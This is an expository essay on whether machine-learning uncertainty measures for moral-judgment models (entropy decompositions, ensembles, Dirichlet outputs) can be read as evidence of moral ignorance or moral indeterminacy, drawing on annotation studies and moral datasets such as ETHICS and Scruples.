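# Reading machine-learning uncertainty as moral ignorance or moral indeterminacy

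## Two kinds of model uncertainty and two kinds of unsettled moral question

Machine-learning researchers train models to predict moral judgments. Such a model takes a short description of what someone did and returns a probability that a person would call it wrong. For hard cases, the probability is often in the middle of the range. Researchers commonly divide this uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process that produces the labels, and more data usually reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who fully knew that process but had only the features available to the model, and most writers call it irreducible.

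Moral philosophers draw a distinction that seems similar. Moral ignorance is not knowing the determinate answer to a moral question. Moral indeterminacy is the lack of a determinate answer, in which case, on most accounts, there is nothing further to find out. One might therefore take a model's epistemic uncertainty as a sign of moral ignorance and its aleatoric uncertainty as a sign of moral indeterminacy.

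Suppose a dataset contains the sentence "Ann read her partner's messages" and nothing else about Ann. One hundred annotators, people whose judgments serve as training or test labels, each mark the sentence "wrong" or "not wrong", and they split evenly. The shares of annotators who give each answer make up the sentence's label distribution, and a model that has learned this distribution well will assign "wrong" a probability of one half. On the proposed reading, enough annotators and a good enough model could show that the question of whether Ann acted wrongly has no answer.

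### Origin of the terms

"Aleatoric" means relating to chance, and "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. Engineers who analyse risk used the pair before it became common in machine learning. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind load on a building. The wind varies by chance, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, and longer records give better estimates. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025), a few machine-learning researchers had already used the words when work by Yarin Gal and co-authors in 2016 and 2017 made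 them popular. Part of that work, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), describes aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about which model generated the data, which enough data would remove.

In one of Kendall and Gal's examples, a model that estimates distances from a photograph should be very uncertain about a featureless wall. This uncertainty counts as aleatoric because more photographs of the same sort would not remove it, but the wall is still a definite distance from the camera. In engineering and computer vision, then, irreducible uncertainty did not suggest that the question lacked an answer. Anyone who reads it that way in the moral case needs a separate reason for doing so.

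### The entropy formula

The usual way of measuring the two parts relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution *p* over possible labels *y*, the entropy in bits is

$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits, and complete certainty in one answer has 0 bits.

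A single model's prediction is not enough to separate the two sources of uncertainty, because a 50% could come from either. Researchers therefore use a collection of models that all fit the training data reasonably well. They may train the same network several times from different random starting points, or draw many settings of its internal weights from a probability distribution over the settings that the data leave plausible. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, compared collections of five and thirty models at labelling emotions in text. The epistemic part was zero by construction for their single-model baseline, because there were no other models for it to differ from.

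With *M* models, where *p<sub>m</sub>* is the distribution that model *m* gives over the labels, the formula is

$$H\Big[\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big] \;=\; \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[p_m] \;+\; I(y;m).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The next term is the average of the models' individual entropies, and this is the aleatoric part. The remaining term is the mutual information between the label and the model, and this is the epistemic part. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it here as the reduction in label uncertainty that would come from knowing the model's parameters. It can never be negative, because the entropy of an averaged prediction is never lower than the average of the individual entropies. *Provable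 Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) calls this perhaps the most commonly studied way of dividing uncertainty, though researchers dispute whether the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit its two terms.

Two models are enough to show how the formula behaves. Suppose both take in the sentence about Ann.

| Probability of "wrong", model A | Probability of "wrong", model B | Averaged prediction | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
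|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

When model A gives "certainly wrong" and model B gives "certainly not wrong", each model's prediction has zero entropy, so the aleatoric part is zero. The averaged prediction is an even split, which carries one bit of uncertainty. Learning which model was right would settle the label, so the whole bit is epistemic. When both models give 50–50, learning which was right would change nothing, so the whole bit is aleatoric. The last row is a mixture. The models lean strongly in opposite directions, and learning which to trust would remove a little over half of the uncertainty. The formula is useful in practice because the averaged prediction is the same in every row, so a user who saw only "50% wrong" could not tell these situations apart.

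More data should make the models agree. With a hundred votes on Ann's sentence, the estimated share of "wrong" answers has a standard error of five percentage points. With ten thousand votes, the error would be half a point. If the new annotators kept dividing evenly, models trained on their votes would all approach 50–50. The epistemic part would shrink towards zero, and one bit of uncertainty would remain. On the standard reading, Ann's case would then belong in the middle row of the table.

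### Moral ignorance, moral indeterminacy and missing facts

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) contains a good example of moral ignorance. Alice has £20, which she could spend on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she does not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. If that question has a determinate answer, Alice is morally ignorant of it. The book's own term, moral uncertainty, is broader. It covers any uncertainty that stems from moral rather than descriptive matters, so a person could be morally uncertain about a question that has no answer.

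The example of moral indeterminacy comes from Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts*. Suppose that morality forbids breaking promises, and that you are choosing between Mary and Fred for party president. Fred's policies are much better, but at a party some time ago you said something to Mary about voting for her. You remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly sober enough to bind yourself nor clearly too drunk. This is a borderline case of promising, because the word "promise" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. You ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to, and although you know all the facts, they do not settle whether you did.

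Williams sets this beside a version in which you simply cannot remember whether you promised. There the doubt concerns a plain fact. A witness could clear it up, and your grasp of morality need not improve at all. The borderline version is different in a way that matters here. A person who is uncertain in the ordinary sense can wonder about the answer, look for evidence, and hope it comes out one way. All of this seems out of place, as Williams remarks, for someone who already knows that there is no fact to be found. (Some philosophers deny that there are such cases, and hold that even vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can locate.)

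Ann's case can be unsettled in each of these ways, depending on how one fills in the details. The sentence leaves out whether her partner had given her permission, a fact that one question to the couple might settle. Suppose instead that everyone knows she had no permission and had good reason to suspect an affair. People may still not know how much a partner's privacy weighs against such a suspicion. If there is a right answer, this is moral ignorance. Or suppose her partner had once handed her the phone to look up a train and told her to use it whenever she liked. Whether that amounts to consent to her reading his messages may be a borderline matter, and if the wrongness of what she did depends on consent, it may be indeterminate whether she did wrong. The annotators saw only one sentence, and the same fifty-fifty vote is compatible with all three versions of the case.

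### The two claims and their appeal

The proposed match consists of two claims. The ignorance claim is that if a model's uncertainty about an item is reducible, meaning that more data would shrink it, then the moral question has an answer that people have yet to find. The indeterminacy claim is that if the label noise is irreducible, meaning that annotators would stay divided however many took part, then there is no fact about whether the act was wrong. One claim could be true and the other false, so each needs its own test.

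Matching the two divisions is appealing partly because both sort open questions by whether further inquiry would help. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by whether more data could reduce them, and Williams's remark about evidence is similar. The match would also be useful in practice, because philosophers argue about indeterminacy one case at a time, whereas a collection of models estimates both kinds of uncertainty for every item in a dataset. If the match held, a developer could pay for more labels or more moral reflection where epistemic uncertainty was large, and have the system report that a question has no settled answer where aleatoric uncertainty was large.

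There was also early evidence that models are more uncertain about harder moral questions. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) covered 28 large language models. Most gave commonsense answers on scenarios with low moral ambiguity and were highly uncertain on scenarios with high ambiguity. But most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, as they stood in 2023, were confident on both. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem. Models matched the spread of human judgments well where people mostly agreed and much worse where people were divided. On the most contested dilemmas, even the best-performing models frequently defaulted to a single dominant judgment. A model's confidence evidently depends a good deal on how its makers built and trained it, which is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions about morality from it.

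Several groups have come close to the indeterminacy claim, mostly through their choice of words. In *Subjective Logic Encodings*, Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025) treat annotation as a kind of measurement. They argue that even perfectly reliable and confident annotators may label the same item differently, and that such disagreement indicates aleatoric uncertainty in the thing itself, as with a dice roll. The subjective tasks they name are sentiment and hate speech, and they do not extend the claim to moral verdicts. Their scheme would also make that extension awkward. A philosopher looking for indeterminacy would start with borderline examples, but the paper lists these among the causes of low annotator confidence, which it counts as measurement noise rather than as uncertainty inherent in the event.

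*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) uses more than 250,000 moral annotations, made by nearly 700 people, of over 100,000 texts from social networks, news and forums. It describes aleatoric uncertainty as "inherent human disagreement". But the labels record which moral concern a text expresses, such as care, fairness or loyalty, and a person can agree that a post appeals to loyalty without having any view on whether the post is right. The statistical model is a bigger problem for the indeterminacy claim, because it assumes that each text has one true category and estimates how often each annotator misses it, even though the paper calls the disagreement inherent.

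Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, study the same kind of label and again focus on aleatoric uncertainty. They are more explicit about where disagreement comes from, listing the fuzziness of the phenomenon, the ambiguity of language, and the annotators' backgrounds and experiences. Of these sources, only the fuzziness of the phenomenon looks much like indeterminacy.

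The closest real data to Ann's case is a dataset that Russo and colleagues built from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. It contains 1,618 dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school, and 51,776 judgments of right or wrong, about 32 per dilemma. Earlier work often reduced such judgments to a single label, but Russo and colleagues keep the whole distribution because, they say, moral dilemmas "rarely have a single correct answer". This is very close to the indeterminacy claim, but they assume it rather than establish it, since comparing human votes with model votes could not show whether a correct answer exists.

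*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) comes close to matching the two kinds of model uncertainty with the two kinds of unsettled moral question, from a policy perspective. It contrasts unwanted epistemic uncertainty with unavoidable uncertainty that arises from evolving values, conflicting social norms and the difficulty of turning abstract principles into behaviour. But values can change and norms can conflict even over a question that has a correct answer, so this unavoidable uncertainty does not establish moral indeterminacy.

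Research on emotion has taken a similar approach further. Inoshita and Ueno trained their models on Reddit comments that three to five annotators each had sorted into 28 emotion categories. They interpreted aleatoric uncertainty as ambiguity intrinsic to emotion concepts, and checked whether annotators disagreed more about emotions with more of it. The rank correlation over 23 emotions was 0.49 for their best method when they trained it on the full distribution of votes, with a wide confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.78. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) draws on this and related experiments to argue that the meaning of an emotion is a distribution with an irreducible component, not a single label. This inference has the same form as the indeterminacy claim about morals, but is probably easier to accept, because the feeling a comment conveys may well depend on how readers take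 it, while many people think an act can be wrong regardless of how people judge it.

Fewer researchers have made the ignorance claim. Skorski and Landowska use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean how a model's performance varies across domains and moral concerns, which is a matter of the model's competence. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) studied what it called moral uncertainty by giving 32 open-source language models thousands of trolley problems, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. It divided the models' entropy with a formula of the same form as the standard one, but averaged over scenarios instead of models. Suppose that sparing the younger group requires the answer "case 1" in half of the scenarios and "case 2" in the rest. A model that always spares the young, with complete confidence, then has a total entropy of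 1 bit, an average entropy of 0 and a mutual information of 1 bit, the same figures as in the top row of the table above. The mutual information in this study therefore measures how far the answer depends on the scenario, and a high value is no sign that the model lacks a moral answer that more data would supply.

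## Deciding what the labels stand for

Before asking whether a model's uncertainty is reducible, we have to say what the uncertainty is about. For a model trained on moral judgments, it could be about any of three things: the next answer (whether the next annotator will mark Ann's act "wrong"), the vote share (the proportion of some population that would mark it "wrong"), or the verdict (whether the act is wrong).

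With few labels, all three are uncertain and easy to confuse. They become easier to tell apart as labels accumulate. Suppose annotators keep splitting evenly over "Ann read her partner's messages". The table gives the remaining uncertainty in bits, with the vote share rounded to the nearest percentage point so that it also has an entropy.

| Votes so far | Next answer | Vote share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
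| 100 | 1 | about 4.4 | not fixed by the votes |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 1.2 | not fixed by the votes |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | almost 0 | not fixed by the votes |

A million votes determine the vote share almost exactly, but they make the next annotator's answer no easier to predict than a hundred votes do. The last column has no numbers because inferring anything about the verdict from votes requires an assumption about how people's answers depend on it.

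A small calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Let *a* be the chance that an annotator says "wrong" when an act like Ann's is wrong, and *b* the chance of the same answer when it is not. Someone who starts with even odds, and who treats the annotators as independent, should conclude after *k* "wrong" votes out of *n* that the odds of the act's being wrong are

$$\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right)^{n-k}.$$

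Take 100 votes, split evenly. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the odds stay even, and no number of further split votes will move them. If the annotators are lenient, with *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.3, the same votes give odds of about 6,000 to 1 that Ann did wrong. If they are severe, with *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0.5, the odds are about 6,000 to 1 that she did not. (The formula also takes for granted that there is an answer, so it could never deliver the result that there is none.)

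For photographs of birds, an ornithologist could estimate *a* and *b* by checking some of the labels, but nobody has an agreed set of checked moral verdicts. Models like Skorski and Landowska's, which assume one true label per item, can estimate such rates from patterns of agreement alone. However, they recover whichever hidden category best explains the agreement, which could be wrongness or what people in this group disapprove of.

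Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out an alternative in which the true label may differ between annotators, so two people can disagree without either being in error. They also offer a test of which assumption suits a given dataset, and apply it to judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. If the test favoured individual truths on moral data, we would learn something about the annotators rather than about morality. A moral realist, who thinks that moral facts do not depend on opinion, could accept that annotators apply stable standards of their own and still think some of those standards are mistaken.

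The best-known dispute about this concerned Delphi, a model that returned moral judgments on short descriptions of everyday situations. Its makers trained it on 1.7 million examples that they called descriptive judgments (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues replied that even a very good model of this kind could only be expected to reproduce a poll of the people who supplied the data. They contrasted it with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, where the average guess was very close and could be checked by weighing the ox. They also deny that morality has a single verifiable answer of that sort, but the point about polls doesn't depend on that denial. Even someone who is sure that there is a right answer about Ann has no comparable way to check the labels against it.

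Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formally separate two tasks. One is to predict the distribution of judgments that a population would give on a question. The other is to derive a judgment validly from the principles of a stated moral theory. A model can do either without the other, and they argue that current benchmarks often test the first but are described as testing the second. Even a valid derivation shows that Ann did wrong only if the theory is right.

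### Two readings of one probability

The vote share and the model's confidence are easy to confuse because the same number can express either. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers read a classifier's output both ways. A probability of 0.9 can mean the model's confidence that it is correct, which is accurate if about 90 of every 100 predictions made at that level are right. It can also describe human label variation, in which case it is accurate if 90% of annotators would choose that label for that item.

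A model can pass the confidence test and completely fail the vote-share test. Suppose annotators unanimously label 90 of 100 sentences "wrong" and the other 10 "not wrong". A model that gives every sentence a 0.9 probability of being labelled "wrong" passes the confidence test, because 90% of the sentences have that label. But 0.9 doesn't match the vote share for any sentence, since each share is either 1 or 0.

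Baan and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives no reason to expect the confidence reading to hold. Training looks for the output that makes the observed labels most probable. If *k* of *n* annotators marked a sentence "wrong", the best output *f* is the one that maximises

$$k\log f+(n-k)\log(1-f),$$

and the maximum is at *f* = *k*/*n*. For Ann's sentence that is one half. Training therefore pulls the output towards the share of labels in the data. It also yields a single setting of the model's weights, with nothing to represent the chance that this setting is a poor one.

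The vote-share reading has better support, though still limited. Most language datasets record a single label per item, so a model has to infer the spread of opinion about one sentence from labels on others. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compares human disagreement with several measures of model uncertainty, using 29 models in all. The two were correlated, but on the sentence-pair data the correlations were rather low, and uncertainty did not rise steadily with disagreement. A model's uncertainty is therefore not a safe substitute for polling people.

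Neither reading applies to the moral verdict itself, because the confidence test normally counts a prediction as correct when it matches the recorded label. A model could be perfectly calibrated about what annotators wrote without its confidence being any evidence of whether they were right.

A split vote also doesn't mean that each annotator was in doubt. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports that people judging whether one statement supports another were less confident on items that divided them, but still fairly confident. Those were not moral judgments, but the same could well be true of Ann's case, where half the annotators may be sure that she did wrong and the other half sure that she did not.

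### Descriptive and prescriptive labels

How much annotators disagree depends partly on what the makers of a dataset want from them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims. In descriptive annotation, the makers encourage annotators to give their own views, which produces a detailed survey of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, the makers tell annotators to apply one belief, set out in the guidelines. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels.

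To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement as a percentage and with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
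| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition made no real difference to the disagreement, but detailed guidelines removed most of it, even though the posts were the same throughout and nobody had learned anything new about hatefulness.

Dataset makers could do the same with Ann's sentence by writing a guideline that tells annotators to mark reading another person's messages as wrong unless the text mentions permission. Nearly everyone would then mark her sentence "wrong", and the label entropy would fall from 1 bit to almost nothing. A guideline that presumes permission between partners would lower the entropy just as far, but with the opposite label. Since the two guidelines produce equal agreement on opposite labels, that agreement cannot settle the moral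 question. In both cases, the dataset makers remove the disagreement by choosing a rule. If annotators still differ, Röttger and colleagues advise checking whether someone misapplied the guideline or whether it has a gap, and neither would be a sign of moral indeterminacy.

This is a problem for the indeterminacy claim, because whether annotators stay divided can depend on a page of instructions. It seems right to count only descriptive labels, but then we can't draw moral conclusions from label noise until someone has checked how it arose.

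A labelling rule can also produce high agreement while failing to capture the concept that people cared about. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe an earlier study that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. Its coders agreed well, but the scheme placed *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights, which few viewers would have done.

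Selecting examples by agreement also removes disagreement from the labels. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built the ETHICS dataset of over 130,000 examples and deliberately left out ambiguous dilemmas. They had several workers relabel the examples and discarded those with low agreement. For longer scenarios, which came from a Reddit forum, they kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. This limits the label entropy of each post to about 0.29 bits, however divided people are on moral questions. They also tested whether the uncertainty of three language models could separate clear scenarios from about 1,000 contentious ones. The models scored between 56% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. They were small by present standards, but their training data had also given them little chance to learn which scenarios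 divide people.

### Several quantities called "aleatoric"

Even when a dataset is descriptive and includes hard cases, it may be unclear what a researcher means by "aleatoric uncertainty". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that researchers have used the term for several quantities that are equal only in special cases. These include the entropy of the process that generates the training data, the entropy of the data used for evaluation, and the entropy that would remain in the model's prediction after training on unlimited data.

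Ann's sentence could have a different value for each. Suppose the training labels come from a forum whose members split 50–50 on it, which is 1 bit, and the developers evaluate the model against a panel of family counsellors who split 90–10, which is 0.47 bits. Suppose also that the model is too crude to distinguish Ann's sentence from others about people looking through a partner's things, and that the forum's votes on that group split 80–20 overall. With unlimited data, the model will settle on 80%, which is 0.72 bits. A report that "the aleatoric uncertainty is high" might refer to any of these values, and the last is partly due to the model's crudeness.

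"Irreducible" needs the same care, because whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data one has in mind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that a single observation of another kind can remove uncertainty that no amount of the usual data would. Ann's missing permission is an example, since her partner could supply what no number of further votes would.

Moreover, noise in the labels need not be uncertainty about the thing of interest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* mentions someone who wants to know a coin's bias and has only the results of tosses. If the coin is fair, the outcome of the next toss always has 1 bit of uncertainty, but enough tosses leave almost no doubt about the bias. Reporting the 1 bit as uncertainty about the bias would therefore be a mistake. Similarly, if annotators click carelessly or picture different couples,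 their labels will be noisy even if the moral verdict is determinate. Noiseless labels don't guarantee a correct verdict either, since annotators can be unanimous but mistaken.

The comparison with the coin is exact for the vote share, which is what the votes tend towards in the long run. It would extend to the verdict only if being wrong were the same thing as being judged wrong by enough people. Some philosophers hold roughly this view. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) considers an anti-realist, who denies that there are objective moral facts and concludes that data on people's decisions are the closest one can get to measuring ethical behaviour. The paper largely concedes this, but objects that researchers often present sociological facts as though they were ethical facts. Anyone who equates the verdict with the vote needs to say so and defend it, because the data will look the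 same whether or not the two are equivalent.

### Questions to ask of a dataset

A vote share describes the views of the population sampled, but many datasets don't represent any particular population. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. They cite one study that had 641 annotators, but for only 15 examples. The ETHICS labels came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave the commonsense test items to annotators in India, whose answers matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time. That is high agreement for items chosen to be uncontroversial, but it leaves some room for cultural difference. The Reddit judgments that Russo and colleagues collected come from people who chose to comment on disputes between strangers.

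Labels can depend on exactly what people were asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), some people judged whether a picture or comment broke a rule, and others judged only whether it had the features that the rule prohibited. For instance, one group might decide whether a dog broke an apartment building's pet code, while the other decided whether it was large. The answers should logically match, but with 20 people per item in each group, the share of violations, whether stated outright or implied by the reported features, differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and online comments, and by about 20 for school meals and pets. People were generally more willing to report the features than to declare a violation. So people may split differently on "Did Ann invade her partner's privacy?" than on "Did Ann do wrong?", even if they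 all think that invading privacy is always wrong.

What a label stands for depends on the text people judged as well as the question they answered. Russo and colleagues had a language model rewrite each Reddit post in more abstract terms to stop the models they were testing from recognising it, but the human votes were on the original posts. Any detail that influenced the voters but was lost in the rewriting is context hidden from the tested models.

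What a label stands for depends partly on which answers people could give. The forum allowed five verdicts, including that everyone was at fault, that nobody was, and that there was not enough information. Russo and colleagues kept only the two that blame or clear the person asking. By their count these made up 98.6% of the verdicts, so the loss is small overall, but a careful reader might well answer "not enough information" about Ann. Forced-choice formats, which offer only "wrong" and "not wrong", would record that reader's answer as a vote for one side.

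The wording of the options can hide a hard case completely. The commonsense part of ETHICS records whether the character *clearly should not* have done what they did. If every annotator thought Ann's case was finely balanced, none would say that she clearly should not have read the messages. They would all give the same label, and the label entropy would be zero.

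## Measuring the reducible and irreducible parts

A prediction of 50% for Ann's sentence could mean that the votes divide evenly or that the model is unsure how they divide. To find out which, researchers either compare the predictions of several models or train one model to predict a distribution over the possible vote shares.

### Comparing several models

To see how the entropy formula works, suppose five networks, trained on the same labels from different random starts, assign the label "wrong" probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for Ann's sentence.

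1. Average the five probabilities. The result is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Calculate the entropy of each network's own prediction (0.88, 0.97, 1, 0.97 and 0.88 bits) and take the average. The result is 0.94 bits, the aleatoric part.
3. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The remaining 0.06 bits are the epistemic part.

The epistemic part is only 0.06 bits, even though the networks' estimates of the vote share range from 30% to 70%. It is small because the formula measures uncertainty about the next answer. Knowing which network was right would hardly help predict a single annotator's vote, though it would help a great deal in predicting the result of a poll. A low epistemic score is therefore weak evidence that a model can accurately predict how people's votes divide.

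Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout takes less because it requires training only one network. Researchers run that network many times on the same sentence, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time. The runs give slightly different probabilities, which researchers put into the formula as if they came from separate networks.

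Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that how much models disagree depends partly on how developers train them. Training each network on a different random resample of the data makes the networks more diverse, which raises the epistemic score, while training them all on the full dataset tends to lower it. The learning rate, the batch size and several other settings also matter, and developers usually choose these without considering diversity. Two teams with identical votes on Ann's sentence could therefore easily report different amounts of epistemic uncertainty.

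Heiss and colleagues correct for this with two adjustable constants. One makes every model more or less confident, and the other moves the models' predictions further apart or closer together. Their method picks the pair of constants that predicts best on a separate set of labelled examples, and on text classification it reduced a standard measure of prediction error by up to 15%. But it can't determine how much of the uncertainty about a sentence like Ann's is epistemic. If two models give her sentence 0.7 and 0.3, and the method doubles the distance between them in log-odds, their predictions become about 0.84 and 0.16, and the epistemic part rises from 0.12 to 0.38 bits. The averaged prediction stays at 0.5, and the method scores only averaged predictions, so votes on this sentence could never show which epistemic figure was right.

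### Predicting a distribution over vote shares

The other approach is to train one model to report how likely each possible vote share is. With two answers, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. They work like counts. Someone who begins by regarding every vote share as equally likely, and then sees *a* − 1 votes for "wrong" and *b* − 1 for "not wrong", should end up with Beta(*a*, *b*). Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and its standard deviation is

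$$\sqrt{\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}}.$$

Beta(5,5) and Beta(500,500) both have a mean of 0.5, so an ordinary classifier would output 50% in either case, but their standard deviations are about 0.15 and 0.016. The table also includes Beta(1,1), which treats all vote shares as equally likely, and uses the entropy formula to split each distribution's 1 bit of total uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts.

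| Distribution | Equivalent votes on each side | Standard deviation | Range with 95% probability | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0 | 0.29 | 2.5% to 97.5% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Beta(5,5) | 4 | 0.15 | 21% to 79% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Beta(500,500) | 499 | 0.016 | 47% to 53% | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Even when the vote share is completely unknown, the epistemic part is only 0.28 bits. The standard deviation is easier to interpret for questions about how people divide.

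### The Scruples dataset

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, applied this idea to moral judgments. They collected 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgments from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues later used. In one anecdote, the writer shuts the door on a salesperson before he can say anything, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson. Half the anecdotes had eight judgments or fewer. Lourie and colleagues kept all five of the forum's verdicts. In the data they set aside for tuning, 54.4% of votes blamed the other person, 29.8% blamed the writer, 8.9% blamed nobody, 4.8% blamed everybody, and 2.1% were requests for more information.

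Lourie and colleagues also built a simpler set of 10,000 short dilemmas by pairing actions from the anecdotes and asking paid workers which was less ethical. One pair compares telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs, and all five workers thought the library remark was worse. The workers were vetted with a program that scores people's reliability by how well they agree with others, which may have removed some real disagreement in advance.

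Lourie and colleagues made a small change to a standard classifier. The last layer of such a classifier computes a score *z* for each verdict, turns it into *e<sup>z</sup>*, and divides by the sum over all verdicts to get shares that add up to 1. The division discards the overall size of the numbers. Lourie and colleagues kept the undivided numbers and used them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two answers. With two verdicts, a standard layer returns 50% for each whether both scores are 1.6 or both are 6.2, while the changed model gives roughly Beta(5,5) in the first case and Beta(500,500) in the second.

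The model learns these numbers from vote counts. For two answers, the probability of *k* "wrong" votes out of *n* is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,\frac{B(k+a,\;n-k+b)}{B(a,b)},$$

where *B* is the beta function, a standard function related to factorials. Training adjusts *a* and *b* to make the observed counts as probable as possible. Take ten votes. Beta(500,500) gives a 5–5 split a probability of about 25% and a unanimous vote, in either direction, about 0.2%. Beta(1,1) gives each of the eleven possible counts the same 9%. Repeated 5–5 splits therefore push the parameters up, and unanimous votes whose direction the model could not foresee push them down.

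Lourie and colleagues describe the spread of the predicted distribution as model uncertainty, in contrast to disagreement intrinsic to the question. Whether more data would shrink the spread depends on the kind of data. Suppose the network can't tell apart a group of sentences whose true vote shares run from 20% to 80%. Even if it trained on a million of them, the best fit would still be a wide distribution, because the shares vary that much. More votes on Ann's own sentence would narrow the range for her case, and so might a network that could tell the sentences apart.

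Lourie and colleagues evaluated the models with cross-entropy, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each recorded answer. Lower scores are better. They used natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A perfect score of zero is impossible because nobody can predict which answer a particular annotator will give on a divisive post. They therefore estimated the score of a hypothetical oracle that is given the true vote share for every post but not the individual votes.

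Taking the recorded vote shares at face value would make the oracle look too good. If opinion on a post is evenly divided, three voters will still all agree one time in four, and the post will seem to cause no disagreement. The estimate allows for this by combining the distribution of vote shares across the whole dataset with each post's own votes to get a range of plausible shares, then averaging the oracle's score over that range. In simulations with a known answer, the estimated cross-entropy was at most 1.1% off.

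Their best model was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with the Dirichlet layer added. Its test scores, in nats, were as follows.

| Data | Uniform guessing | Best model | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | 1.609 | 1.030 | 0.742 |
| Short dilemmas | 0.693 | 0.566 | 0.498 |

On the short dilemmas, the model came close to the floor of 0.498 nats, which is about the entropy of an 80–20 split. Most of the remaining uncertainty was disagreement between the workers. On the anecdotes, the gap between the model and the floor was four times as large. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to following a complicated story, not to a lack of basic moral judgments. Reading the anecdotes also helped the model less than the table's comparison with uniform guessing suggests, because someone who ignored the text and always predicted the forum's overall mix of verdicts would score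 about 1.13, counting every judgment equally.

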